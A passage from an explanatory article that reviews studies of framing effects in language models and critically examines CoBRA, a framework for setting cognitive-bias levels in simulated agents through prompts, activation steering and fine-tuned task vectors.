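Here p is the share of answers that choose a given option, such as the gamble. A model that compares averages takes the gamble when the outcomes are gains (an average of 4,000 against a certain 3,500) and refuses it when they are losses. Its p is 1 for gains and 0 for losses, which gives a perfect consistency score of 1. A person who takes the certain gain but gambles on the loss has a p of 0 for gains and 1 for losses, and also scores 1. This is the switch from caution to risk that Tversky and Kahneman found, and a high consistency score can't rule it out. Scoring consistency this way may also explain why the human participants seemed much less sensitive to framing than the conversational models did.

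The two options in each of Ge and colleagues' items also have different average outcomes, so a model that calculates the averages will find that one option is better. In the disease problem the averages are equal, as GPT-4 found. In the August 2026 preprint, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120B showed a large framing effect once the prompt named the experiment. Reasoning models may well be less prone to risky-choice framing by default, but they can still show it.

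Models are also sensitive to the wording of a probability. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios in which someone asks whether to take a serious step, such as having a treatment or making an investment. One wording might give a 60 percent chance of a good outcome, and the other a 40 percent chance of not getting one. The scenarios don't include a sure option with reworded outcomes, so they are closer to attribute framing. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and their answers differed between the two wordings in 32.4 percent of cases. The rate was 63.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4 percent for GPT-5, 32.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B.

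Reversals between "yes" and "no" made up only 0.63 percent of all cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. The models also rated the proposed action as riskier under loss wording, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20 percent and by 0.11 when it was 80 percent.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them reduced the rate of changed answers from 34.2 to 22.8 percent. Stating both probabilities in a standard form reduced it to 6.7 percent. The second remedy works better because it makes the two prompts nearly the same. It is a good way to write a prompt, but it doesn't show that the models have become less sensitive to wording.

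### What else can look like a framing effect

Suppose a model always picks the first option. If the sure option comes first under gain wording and second under loss wording, F will be 100 points, even though the content had no effect on the model's choice. If the sure option always comes first, as in Talboy and Fuller's prompts, the same behavior gives an F of zero and can hide a real effect. Using both orders under both wordings separates the two effects. For example, under gain wording a model might choose the sure option 90 percent of the time when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second. Under loss wording, the figures might be 60 and 20 percent. The averages are 70 and 40 percent, so the framing effect is 30 points and the order effect is 40. Jones and Steinhardt varied the letter and the position separately, because a model can choose the option labeled A more often wherever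 it appears.

A model may also favour the word "yes" or "no" itself. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reworded moral dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. If a model answers "no" when asked whether a nurse should report a colleague's mistake, and "no" again when asked in a new conversation whether she should keep quiet about it, it has given opposite advice. They tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and most leaned towards "no" in this way, whereas people did not. They think this bias probably comes from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. It can reverse a model's moral advice, but it isn't a gain-loss effect, and a framing test would mix the two effects if "yes" meant the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other.

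Models may also react to any rewording, even one that keeps the frame. Researchers can check for this by writing several paraphrases of each wording and testing whether gain and loss versions differ more than paraphrases within the same frame do. Chandramouli and Gernand compared their original scenarios with two paraphrases that kept the same numbers and frame. Without cards, F varied across the three versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. In the models where F varies most, the direction of the effect may be reliable, but a value of F from a single pair of prompts is not.

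Refusals should be counted separately, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi did. In their tests, which did not include framing, the largest Llama 2 gave no answer in 41.7 percent of runs. Suppose that in 100 runs with gain wording, a model takes the sure option 60 times, gambles 20 times and refuses 20 times, and that in 100 runs with loss wording the figures are 30, 20 and 50. The sure option falls by 30 points as a share of all runs, but only by 15 points, from 75 to 60 percent, as a share of actual choices, so half of the apparent effect comes from refusals. Leaving refusals out altogether can also mislead. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 98.1 percent of the changed answers involved "uncertain", and without those answers wording would have seemed hardly to matter.

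Repeated sampling measures how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. A model that takes the sure option 60 percent of the time under both wordings has no framing effect, but if you ask it once under each, its two answers will differ 48 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran each prompt three times on three of their models. Answers differed in 7.1 percent of comparisons between runs of the same conversational prompt and in 34.3 percent of comparisons between different wordings, so random variation explains only a small part of their result.

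More runs also make F more precise. With n runs per wording, and p_G and p_L for the shares that take the sure option under gain and loss wording, the standard error is

SE = √[(p_G(1 − p_G) + p_L(1 − p_L)) / n]

If a model matched the students' 72 and 22 percent, the difference between the two wordings would have a 95 percent margin of about 38 points either way with ten runs per wording, and 11 points with 120. With ten runs, a steering method that halved the effect would be hard to tell from one that did nothing. More runs of the same prompts make the estimate more precise only for those prompts, so testing whether the effect holds for other decisions requires new scenarios.

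## How is a bias turned into an adjustable setting?

To set a bias rather than only detect it, a researcher needs a test that a program can repeat after every adjustment and a control that changes the test's result. CoBRA provides both. Liu and colleagues published it at CHI 2026, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, where it won a Best Paper Award, according to the UC San Diego Design Lab (2026). They built it for simulations in which language models play people, such as the residents of a town or the users of a social network.

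### Can a description of a character set the bias?

Researchers usually create a simulated person by describing them in the prompt. In a pilot experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether such a description changes the framing effect in a predictable way. They borrowed a character, John Lin, from *Generative Agents*, a 2023 simulation of a small town. One prompt described him as a pharmacy shopkeeper, another described him as a professor of economics, and a third had no description. Some earlier work on people suggests that economists are less prone to framing effects, so the professor prompt should produce a smaller effect than the other two.

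Each question described a threat, such as a disease expected to kill 600 people, and two programmes. Program A "will save 200 people" and Program B "will result in 400 people dying". The model chose one of five answers, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. If f is the share of responses that give each answer, the score is

score = 2f(strongly A) + f(somewhat A) − f(somewhat B) − 2f(strongly B)

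The score runs from −2 to 2, and zero means no preference on average. Each combination of model and character produced 150 responses, ten for each of 15 scenarios. The table shows the scores, which the paper's appendix appears to multiply by 100.

| Model | Economist | Shopkeeper | No description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
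| GPT-4o mini | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Only GPT-4o mini behaved as expected, scoring clearly lower with the economist description than with the shopkeeper description or no description. DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher with the economist than with the shopkeeper, and Gemma 2 scored higher with the economist than with no description.

Even the result for GPT-4o mini is uncertain. Liu and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, and set the limit at half a point. The test showed that the economist's differences were negligible in the other three models but not in GPT-4o mini, where they were 0.31 and 0.33. That doesn't establish that the differences in GPT-4o mini are real. With the reported standard deviation of 1.498, an ordinary test for a difference gives p-values of about 0.07 and 0.055, both just above the usual threshold of 0.05.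 The two descriptions also differ in more than the profession. In the appendix, the shopkeeper's begins "John Lin is" and the economist's begins "You are John Lin".

Liu and colleagues also found that models given the same description answered differently, but the models differed even more when the prompt had no description (a chi-square statistic of 43.8, compared with 31.0 for the economist and 26.3 for the shopkeeper). The models therefore already differed without the descriptions, and adding them didn't remove the differences. This is still a problem for anyone who wants to repeat a simulation with another model.

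### Measure, adjust, measure again

With CoBRA, the researcher chooses a target score for the bias instead of relying on the bias that the description implies. The description can stay in the prompt for everything else. The program gives the model test questions and calculates its score. If the score is too far from the target, the program changes the control coefficient λ and runs the questions again.

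Suppose the target is a framing score of 2.6, and the model scores 1.8 with λ at 0 and 2.2 with λ at 0.5. If the score rose in a straight line, λ = 1 would give 2.6. The program tests λ = 1 and gets 2.9. The target now lies between the scores at 0.5 and 1, so the program draws a straight line between those two points and estimates a λ of about 0.79. It tests that value next, and stops once the score is close enough to the target.

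Liu and colleagues compare the result to turning a dial, but the dial's scale comes from these measurements. *Cognitive Behavior Modeling via Activation Steering* describes a separate framework for varying steering strength in small steps, and reports tipping points where a slight increase flips a model's behaviour. Near such a point, estimating behaviour by drawing a straight line between two measurements could be badly wrong.

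An adjustable bias also makes it easy to cheat. A researcher could run a simulation, see that it didn't produce the expected result, and turn the bias up until it did. Liu and colleagues recommend treating the bias level as part of the experimental design, by registering it in advance where possible, varying it systematically and reporting every setting.

### Four biases, eight experiments

The test questions cover four biases: confirmation bias, framing effects, the authority effect (giving extra weight to what authorities say) and the bandwagon effect (following what other people believe or do). Two adapted experiments test each bias, so that the results of one can be checked against the other.

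| Bias | Original experiment | What the model responds to | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Milgram's obedience study | A claim by an authority, such as a professor who says the Earth is flat | 75 |
| Authority | Stanford prison experiment | A protest by people under the model's command | 30 |
| Bandwagon | Asch's conformity study | A claim that everyone else in the room accepts | 15 |
| Bandwagon | Hotel towel study | News that most guests reuse their towels | 15 |
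| Confirmation | Wason's selection task | A rule and four cards | 15 |
| Confirmation | Lord, Ross and Lepper's death-penalty study | A topic and three articles | 15 |
| Framing | The disease problem | Two descriptions of a programme's outcome | 15 |
| Framing | Insurance and investment choices | Two descriptions of an everyday decision | 15 |

In the Stanford prison experiment of the early 1970s, volunteers played guards and prisoners, so the item puts the model on the side of authority. The towel study found that hotel guests reused towels more often when they learned that most other guests did.

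Each experiment has a template with gaps. In the Milgram version, Liu and colleagues combined 15 claims with five kinds of authority to make the 75 prompts. Milgram's participants had to decide whether to obey an order to hurt someone, but in this adaptation the model only has to say how far it agrees with a claim.

### The Cognitive Bias Index

Every prompt offers five answers, ordered from the most biased to the least. For the professor's claim, they run from "I completely agree", worth 4 points, down to complete disagreement, worth 0. The Cognitive Bias Index is the average number of points, weighted by how likely the model is to give each answer:

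CBI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (5 − j) × Pᵢ(Oⱼ)

Here n is the number of prompts, i counts the prompts, j counts the answers from 1 to 5, and Pᵢ(Oⱼ) is the probability that the model gives answer j to prompt i. Suppose there are just two prompts, with these probabilities:

| Answer | Points | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely agree | 4 | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly agree | 3 | 30% | 40% |
| Neutral | 2 | 20% | 15% |
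| Mostly disagree | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| Completely disagree | 0 | 5% | 0% |

The first prompt scores 4 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.05 = 2.95. The second scores 1.40 + 1.20 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 3.00. The index is their average, 2.975.

The program shuffles the order and labels of the answers, so a model doesn't look biased just because it favours the letter A. But a model that answers at random scores 2 in every experiment, the average of the five values, so a steering method that only scrambled the answers would raise low scores and lower high ones. The average also hides how the answers are spread. A model that is always neutral scores 2, and so does one that agrees completely half the time and disagrees completely the other half, though the two would simulate very different people.

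The number of prompts limits how finely a researcher can set the index. Liu and colleagues calculate its standard error from the variation between prompts. In their example, a standard deviation of 0.45 over 75 prompts gives 0.45/√75, or about 0.05. With the same variation and only 15 prompts, the standard error would be 0.12 and the 95 percent margin roughly 0.23 either way. An agent set to 2.6 on 15 prompts might score 2.4 or 2.8 on another 15 of the same kind.

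A more basic limitation is that the index has no control condition. CoBRA scores only a model's answer with the trigger, whereas Malberg and colleagues subtract the model's answer without the trigger from its answer with it. On CoBRA's authority item, a model that would mostly agree with a claim about the future whoever made it scores 3, even though the authority had no influence. A false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, causes the opposite problem, because a model may reject it so firmly that the professor's support makes no visible difference. The index therefore measures how much the model agrees when an authority is present, and only changes in the index under a fixed set of prompts can provide much information about the authority effect itself. Even then, steering that makes the model more agreeable in general would raise the score.

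### Telling the model how biased to be

CoBRA's simplest control is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to pretend it has a certain bias at a level of L percent, where

L = 100λ

and λ runs from 0 to 1. The prompt defines both ends of the scale. For authority bias, 0 percent means never trusting authority figures and 100 percent means always trusting them. It adds that each level raises the bias by exactly 5 percent. Liu and colleagues use numbers to avoid the inconsistent effects of adverbs such as "very".

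The bottom of this scale is also a bias, because someone who never trusts a doctor about medicine is making a systematic mistake. A prompt that specifies 65 percent would produce an index of 2.6, or 65 percent of 4, only by chance. The loop has to find the percentage that produces 2.6 in a particular model.

To check that the numbers have an effect inside a model, Liu and colleagues recorded its activations at the last token for stated levels between 0 and 100 percent. They then measured how far the activations pointed in the direction they had identified with authority bias. This value rose with the stated level, with a rank correlation above 0.9, so the number does affect the model's activations. However, they had found that direction with other prompts that told the model to pretend it had the bias, so the check partly compares one instruction to pretend with another.

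### Finding and adding a direction

The next method changes the activations. Liu and colleagues first had four commercial models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) write scenarios from many areas of life, each with five possible answers. They kept only the most extreme answers, such as complete agreement and complete disagreement, each with its reasons, because neutral answers carry little information about the bias.

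The model they want to steer then processes each scenario and answer under three prompts. The positive prompt tells it to pretend that it has the bias, the negative prompt tells it to pretend that it doesn't, and the neutral prompt adds nothing. This gives three activation vectors for every token, h⁺, h⁻ and h⁰, and two differences:

Δ₁ = h⁺ − h⁰ and Δ₂ = h⁰ − h⁻

Both differences should point towards more bias, and using two helps separate the bias from refusals. If the positive prompt makes a safety-trained model begin to refuse, the refusal affects Δ₁ but not Δ₂, so a direction that appears in both is more likely to be the bias.

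Liu and colleagues use principal component analysis to extract that shared direction from thousands of differences. This standard method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They use the first principal component, the direction with the most variation, as the steering vector v.

A toy example shows how this can succeed or fail. Suppose the first number in an activation represents the bias and the second represents whether the prompt contains an instruction to pretend. Let the neutral activation be (2, 0), the positive one (3, 0.5) and the negative one (1, 0.5). Positive minus neutral is (1, 0.5), and neutral minus negative is (1, −0.5). The direction that captures most of these differences is (1, 0), the bias. But if an instruction changes the second number by 2 instead of 0.5, the differences become (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the main direction becomes (0, 1). Steering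 along it would change how strongly the model acts as if it had received an instruction. Subtracting h⁻ directly from h⁺ would avoid this, because both prompts contain an instruction and its effect cancels.

Principal component analysis usually starts by subtracting the average of the differences. This example skips that step, which would remove the signal that the two differences share.

To choose which layers to steer, Liu and colleagues tested how well v separated biased from unbiased samples at each layer. They predicted "biased" if the dot product of v and the last token's activation was positive, and "unbiased" if it was negative. (The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.) This test offers some protection against a direction that only detects an instruction, which should do no better than chance because samples of both kinds would contain one. The researchers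 then steered the 15 layers with the highest accuracy, almost half of the 32 layers in Mistral 7B. Each altered layer feeds into the next, so the changes accumulate.

CoBRA has two ways to apply the direction. Linear control adds λv to every activation, the operation described at the start. Projection control adjusts the size of the change to each token:

h′ = h + λ |h · v| v

The factor |h · v| is the size of the activation's existing component along v, ignoring its sign. With v = (1, 0) and λ = 0.5, the two methods give:

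| Activation h | After linear control | After projection control |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2.5, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (−2, 1) | (−1.5, 1) | (−1, 1) |

In the middle row, the activation has no component along the bias direction, so projection control doesn't change it. Liu and colleagues expect this to do less damage to the model's other abilities, since words unrelated to the bias should be unaffected. In the last row, the activation points away from the bias. The formula ignores the sign because multiplying by −2 instead of 2 would push the activation even further away when the researcher wanted more bias. The table also shows that the same value of λ has different effects in the two methods, so a researcher who switches methods has to recalibrate.

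### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

The last method changes the weights. Training all of a model's weights takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues use LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter. For example, a square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. At the adapter size they chose (a rank of 8), LoRA learns two thin matrices with a total of 65,536 entries, about 0.4 percent as many. Multiplying the two gives a full-sized correction to the original matrix.

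They train two adapters on the scenarios from the previous method. One learns from answers that show the bias and the other from answers that resist it. The difference between the resulting weights θ is called a task vector, and it plays the same role as v:

v_task = θ_positive − θ_negative

θ_controlled = θ_original + λ v_task

Suppose one weight starts at 1.0, and training moves it to 1.3 in the biased model and 0.9 in the unbiased one. The difference is 0.4, so λ = 0.5 adds half of that to the starting weight and gives 1.2. Suppose another weight moves from 1.0 to 1.5 in both models, perhaps because both learned to begin an answer with a letter. Its difference is zero, so it stays at 1.0. The subtraction removes the changes that both kinds of training share, as it does with activations. At λ = 1 the first weight would be 1.4, higher than in either trained model, so λ = 1 doesn't reproduce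 the biased model.

Training takes 200 steps, and a researcher can then change the level of bias by adjusting λ, without training again. Like activation steering, this method requires access to the model's weights, so researchers can steer most commercial models only with prompts.

The training material resembles the test because Liu and colleagues' request for scenarios included an example from CoBRA's test questions and asked for the same format, with five answers labelled A to E. The direction and the adapters could therefore partly capture how to fill in this kind of questionnaire. Shuffling the answers at test time rules out a preference for one letter, but not a learned preference for strongly worded agreement.

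### How far can the coefficient go?

If λ is too large in either direction, the model stops giving usable answers. Liu and colleagues describe a model that initially gives the five answers probabilities of 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 percent. After an extreme change, the probabilities might be 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1 percent, with nearly all the rest on irrelevant tokens such as a full stop.

If the answers are in order from most to least biased, the index was originally 3.0. It falls to 0.13 when the new probabilities are used in the formula without rescaling. That score alone would suggest that steering had almost eliminated the bias, when it had actually broken the model. Rescaling the five probabilities to add up to 100 percent gives 2.17, which is just as meaningless, even though it looks like a moderate reduction.

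Liu and colleagues therefore look for the largest and smallest values of λ at which the valid answers keep most of their original probability, for instance more than 90 percent. In the example, the valid answers keep only 6 percent, so its λ is far outside this range. The limits of the range depend on the model and the task. If a model's index only runs from 1.5 to 2.4 within this range, no λ in it will produce a target of 2.6.

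This check tests only whether the model can still answer a multiple-choice question. To find out whether it can still write coherent paragraphs or do arithmetic, a researcher would need something like the 25 unrelated tests that Huang and colleagues ran.

### What the scores mean

An index of 0 sounds like no bias and 4 like the most possible. The answers attached to those numbers are less simple:

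| Item | 4 points | 2 points | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection task | Look only for confirmation | Consider both | Look only for cases where the rule might not apply |
| Articles | Choose only those that support my belief | Choose both equally | Choose only those that challenge it |
| Disease and insurance | Strongly prefer the positive wording | Slightly prefer it | Treat the two as equivalent |

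The selection item shows the model a rule and four cards, as Wason did, but then asks what it "would most likely do" and offers five testing strategies, so the model never chooses which cards to turn over. With the cards A, 4, K and 7, the correct choice is the A and the 7, but it isn't obvious which strategy describes that choice. Both cards could reveal a counterexample, which suggests 0 points. But the A could also confirm the rule, and Liu and colleagues' template describes it as the card most likely to do so, which suggests 1 or 2. A score of zero also doesn't show that the model would solve the task. Under the template's description, a model that took the zero-point answer literally might turn over only the 7, or might even turn over the K, since a rule about vowels doesn't apply to consonants.

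Listing the strategies also makes the task easier, because the answers mention searching for counterexamples, which most people don't think to do. Without the model's choice of cards, a researcher can't tell confirmation bias from matching bias. The labels could also cause confusion, because the template labels the cards A to D and the strategies A to E. A model that replies "A" to say it would turn over the first card could receive 4 points, the score for maximum bias. Shuffling the labels would spread such mistakes over the scale without removing them. The score measures how far a model says it would favour confirmation when given descriptions of the alternatives.

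**The article item** also measures a stated intention. A model reads a topic, such as whether the death penalty deters crime, and short descriptions of articles that support the claim, challenge it or do neither. It then says whether it would choose articles that support "my belief". The model has not been asked what it believes, so the wording presupposes a view. The original participants had known opinions, and they had to read both studies before judging their quality, whereas the model judges no evidence and selects no article. It may say it would consider both sides and then not open the opposing document, as some models did in Xiao and Yu's searches.

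A perfectly balanced reader scores 2 on this scale. A reader who scores 0 reads only what contradicts them, which is as one-sided as reading only what agrees with them. Someone who wants an unbiased agent should therefore set the target near 2 rather than at 0.

**The disease item** differs most from its original. It presents both wordings of the sure option side by side, as if they were two programmes, and leaves out the gamble, so it can't show a switch from caution to risk. A model can score zero by working out that 600 minus 200 is 400. In Talboy and Fuller's test, which presented the wordings separately, GPT-4's choice changed even though similar arithmetic applied.

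Preferring the positive wording may also be reasonable, because Program A is better if the numbers mean "at least". Presenting the wordings as two different programmes encourages that reading, since offering a choice between identical programmes would make little sense. The answers also refer to "the positively framed option", which reveals what the question is about. That could matter a lot for a model such as gpt-oss-120B, which showed almost no framing effect until its prompt mentioned framing.

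None of the five answers favours the negative wording, although the pilot's scale included such answers. A model that preferred Program B could only answer that it was undecided or had no preference, which scores 1 or 0. The index can therefore record a strong response to wording as hardly any bias. Random answers also register as bias, because they average 2 on this scale, the value for a slight preference, whereas they average zero on the pilot's.

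In the insurance item, this gap becomes a contradiction. According to Liu and colleagues' own summary of the research, people are more likely to buy insurance when they read about potential losses. A model that found the loss wording more persuasive would match this human pattern but score lower, because the item gives points for preferring the positive wording. The example also contrasts buying insurance with not buying it, so a model may choose the positive statement simply because it favors buying insurance.

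### Defining bias by responses

Liu and colleagues respond to doubts about what CoBRA measures by defining bias functionally, only by observable responses in validated experiments and not by what happens inside the model. A higher authority score might mean that the model plays its role more fully, defers more to instructions or has changed in some other way, and CoBRA doesn't distinguish between these.

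This is a good reply to the objection that a language model has no cherished beliefs to protect. It helps less with the differences between the items, which are differences in the responses themselves. The definition relies on experiments that were validated only for their particular materials and scoring. For example, replications of the disease problem show that people switch between a sure option and a gamble, but not how they would respond to both descriptions side by side.

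The paired experiments are only a partial check. If steering raises the score on both the disease and insurance items, the effect isn't tied to one story. But the two items have the same five answers, almost word for word, so a general tendency to pick "I strongly prefer the positively framed option" would also raise both scores.

Liu and colleagues note that their tests rely on a model's self-reports, and that later versions could measure its behavior instead. This would be fairly easy for the selection task, since the program could prompt the model at each value of λ to choose which cards to turn over.

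## How closely does behaviour follow the setting?

To test CoBRA, Liu and colleagues raised the control coefficient in small steps and recorded how the Cognitive Bias Index changed. They ran all eight experiments this way on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained to reason.

### Order, steps and range

A good control should raise the score whenever the setting goes up, change it gradually and cover a wide range. Suppose three models give these scores at four increasing settings:

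| Model | Scores | Rank correlation | Average step | Average change between steps | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Jumping | 1.0, 1.0, 1.6, 1.6 | 0.89 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Backwards | 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 | −1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The rank correlation compares the order of the settings with the order of the scores. It is 1 if every increase in the setting raises the score, and −1 if every increase lowers it. The other three measures ignore direction, so the backwards model does as well on them as the steady one.

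Liu and colleagues also report NDCG, a measure of ordering from search engine research, but it is too lenient to be much use here. In its simplest form, it gives the backwards model 0.90 out of 1. In CoBRA's results, average NDCG never falls below 0.97, even where the rank correlation is poor.

These are the averages over the four models and eight experiments:

| Method | Rank correlation | Average step | Average change between steps | Range |
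|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a percentage | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 2.57 |
| Linear control of activations | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 2.10 |
| Projection control of activations | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 1.84 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.86 |

Prompts cover the widest range, but their steps are uneven. Consecutive steps differ in size by more than the average step, as in the jumping model, so a small increase in the percentage may leave the score unchanged or move it a long way. Both kinds of activation steering are much smoother, but they cover about half of the four-point scale on average, so some targets will be out of reach.

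Small steps are useful only if the control works. Liu and colleagues also tried describing the bias in words, from "no authority bias" to "extreme authority bias". The average step was 0.02, the smallest of all, because the descriptions hardly moved the score. The scores' range was below 0.26, and in most experiments the rank correlation was below 0.7.

### Framing and the selection task

The averages combine experiments with very different results. The table shows the rank correlations for the two biases at the centre of this subject, with the standard deviation across models in brackets for the selection task:

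| Method | Disease item | Insurance item | Article item | Selection task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a percentage | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.66 (0.46) |
| Linear control | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.72 (0.43) |
| Projection control | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.43 (0.94) |
| Fine-tuning | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.75 (0.36) |

On the framing items, scores under activation steering follow the order of the settings almost perfectly and cover nearly the whole scale, with ranges between 3.54 and 3.92. On the selection task, the ranges under activation steering are 1.37 and 1.22, and no method has a rank correlation above 0.75.

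Three of the four models probably followed the setting well, and the fourth probably ran backwards, becoming less biased as the coefficient rose. The correlations average 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Because a correlation can't go above 1 or below −1, very few sets of four values have this average and this spread. One set that fits is 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and −0.98, and the others are all close to it. This is an inference from two rounded figures, since Liu and colleagues don't list the models separately in these results.

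The same reasoning applies to the other methods. For each, three models must average about 0.9, while the fourth is close to zero with prompts and linear control and about 0.2 with fine-tuning. The low-scoring model may differ between methods.

The model that moved backwards may not have moved far. Under projection control, the range on the selection task averages 1.22 with a standard deviation of 1.21, so at least one of the four models moved by no more than about 0.6 points. If that was the backwards model, its score may have fallen only slightly when it should have risen. CoBRA's loop measures the score after each adjustment, so it could correct for this by using a negative coefficient. A researcher who calibrates on one experiment and relies on another would not have that correction. All four models followed the setting on the article item, so if the same direction serves both items,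 raising one model's confirmation bias on the article item would lower it on the selection task.

The failure seems specific to the selection item rather than to confirmation bias in general, since steering works well on the article item. The biased choice is explicit in the framing items' answers, which makes them an easier target for a steering vector than the selection item's ambiguous strategies.

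### Do different models agree?

CoBRA is mainly meant to let social scientists get similar behaviour from different models by using the same specification. To test this, Liu and colleagues calibrated each model on one of the two experiments for each bias and compared the models on the other. Their measure, which they call variance, is the average absolute difference between two models' responses to the same question. It fell by 77 percent, from 0.187 in the baselines to 0.043 with CoBRA. For each of the four biases, the fall was between 74 and 81 percent.

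The baselines were models given no instruction and models told to "pretend you have completely" the bias in question. CoBRA's average advantage was 9.2 standard deviations over the models told to pretend and 2.4 over those given no instruction. The 0.187 appears to combine both baselines. If it does, the improvement over models given no instruction is probably smaller than 77 percent.

Agreement between models also doesn't show that they follow the setting, because models that barely move from a shared starting point will agree too. Differences between models fell by 74 percent for confirmation bias, even though one model probably moved in the opposite direction to the setting on the selection task under projection control.

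### Temperature and short explanations

A researcher might calibrate a model at one temperature and run the simulation at another. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. The model divides its scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature makes it choose its highest-scoring answer nearly every time, and a higher one makes the other answers more likely.

Liu and colleagues tested ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, using only Mistral-7B and the authority items adapted from Milgram. They compared every pair of temperatures and counted a difference below 0.5 points as negligible. The largest average difference was 0.068 with projection control and 0.117 with prompts.

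These averages over 21 settings could hide changes that cancel out. A higher temperature makes the five answers more equally likely, which pulls the score towards 2, raising low scores and lowering high ones. However, the reported effect sizes imply that the differences at individual settings varied by only about 0.1 points, so the result looks sound for this model and these items.

The test of reasoning is less convincing. It again used only Mistral-7B, this time with both authority experiments. The model either answered at once or first wrote a rationale of at most 128 tokens, about two or three sentences. The table gives the largest difference in the index between the two conditions:

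| Method | Milgram items | Prison items |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a percentage | 0.464 | 0.682 |
| Projection control | 0.483 | 0.560 |
| Linear control | 0.596 | 0.344 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that activation steering passed the equivalence test at every setting, with differences "well within" the margin of 0.5, but the published maximum differences include 0.560 and 0.596. A setting can't pass the test if its measured difference is larger than the margin, so either some settings failed or the published maximums measure something other than the difference used in the test. They report that the prompt method failed on the prison items.

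Even a difference within the margin could matter. If someone asked for 2.6 and got 2.2 after the model wrote two sentences, the result would be off by a tenth of the whole scale.

Liu and colleagues chose Mistral-7B to represent the other models because they had earlier seen "no significant differences" among them, but the selection-task results make that claim hard to accept.

### Commercial models

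Liu and colleagues also tested the prompt with a percentage on four models through their makers' online services, again using the Milgram items.

| Model | Rank correlation | Average step | Average change between steps | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 2.76 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 2.44 |

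All four of these models did at least slightly better than the smaller open models, which had an average correlation of 0.85 and a range of 1.99 with the same prompts and items. One would expect this from a test of following instructions, because a model that is good at role-play picks an answer that suits the stated percentage. Gemini's large and irregular steps show that this ability doesn't guarantee smooth control. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and the test didn't cover the other three biases or newer systems.

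### From insurance to disease

A setting is more useful if it works on questions other than the ones used to calibrate it. Liu and colleagues took ten character descriptions from *Generative Agents*, varied the coefficient and recorded the framing score on both the insurance and the disease items. The two scores rose together, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.965 with linear control and 0.998 with projection control, and was at least 0.937 for every character.

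Liu and colleagues conclude that the coefficients transfer to "unseen paradigms" without recalibration. But the two items share almost the same answers, so a vector that only made the model favour one sentence could produce the same near-perfect correlation.

A rank correlation also ignores the level of the score. Suppose three settings give 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 on the insurance items and 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 on the disease items. The rank correlation is 1, but a researcher who chose the first setting to get 1.0 on the insurance items would get 2.9 on the disease items. To reuse a setting on new items without recalibrating, the researcher needs to know the average distance between the two scores as well as the rank correlation.

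The authority experiments offer a fairer comparison because they use different sets of answers. The Milgram answers range from agreeing with an expert's claim to rejecting it, and the prison answers range from enforcing obedience to withdrawing. In Mistral-7B, settings that raised the Milgram score also raised the prison score, which a preference for one particular sentence can't explain. A general preference for firm, unqualified answers could still explain it, since the highest-scoring answer in both sets is the most forceful statement of deference or command.

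The ten characters also gave very similar scores at the same setting, differing by less than 5 percent of the average score on the disease items. This makes the setting's effect predictable, as Liu and colleagues want. It also means the character descriptions barely influenced the framing effect, so a researcher who wants an economist and a shopkeeper to differ has to give them different settings.

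### Mood in a simulated news feed

All these results come from multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues ran one open-ended test, based on a 2014 study in which Facebook altered users' news feeds for a week. They summarise the study as finding that users who saw more negative posts then wrote more negative posts.

For the simulation, four commercial models wrote 1,000 negative posts in the style of Facebook. Each simulated user saw a feed with 0 to 15 of them and then wrote a post. A separate program, trained to recognise sentiment in tweets, scored how positive or negative the new post was.

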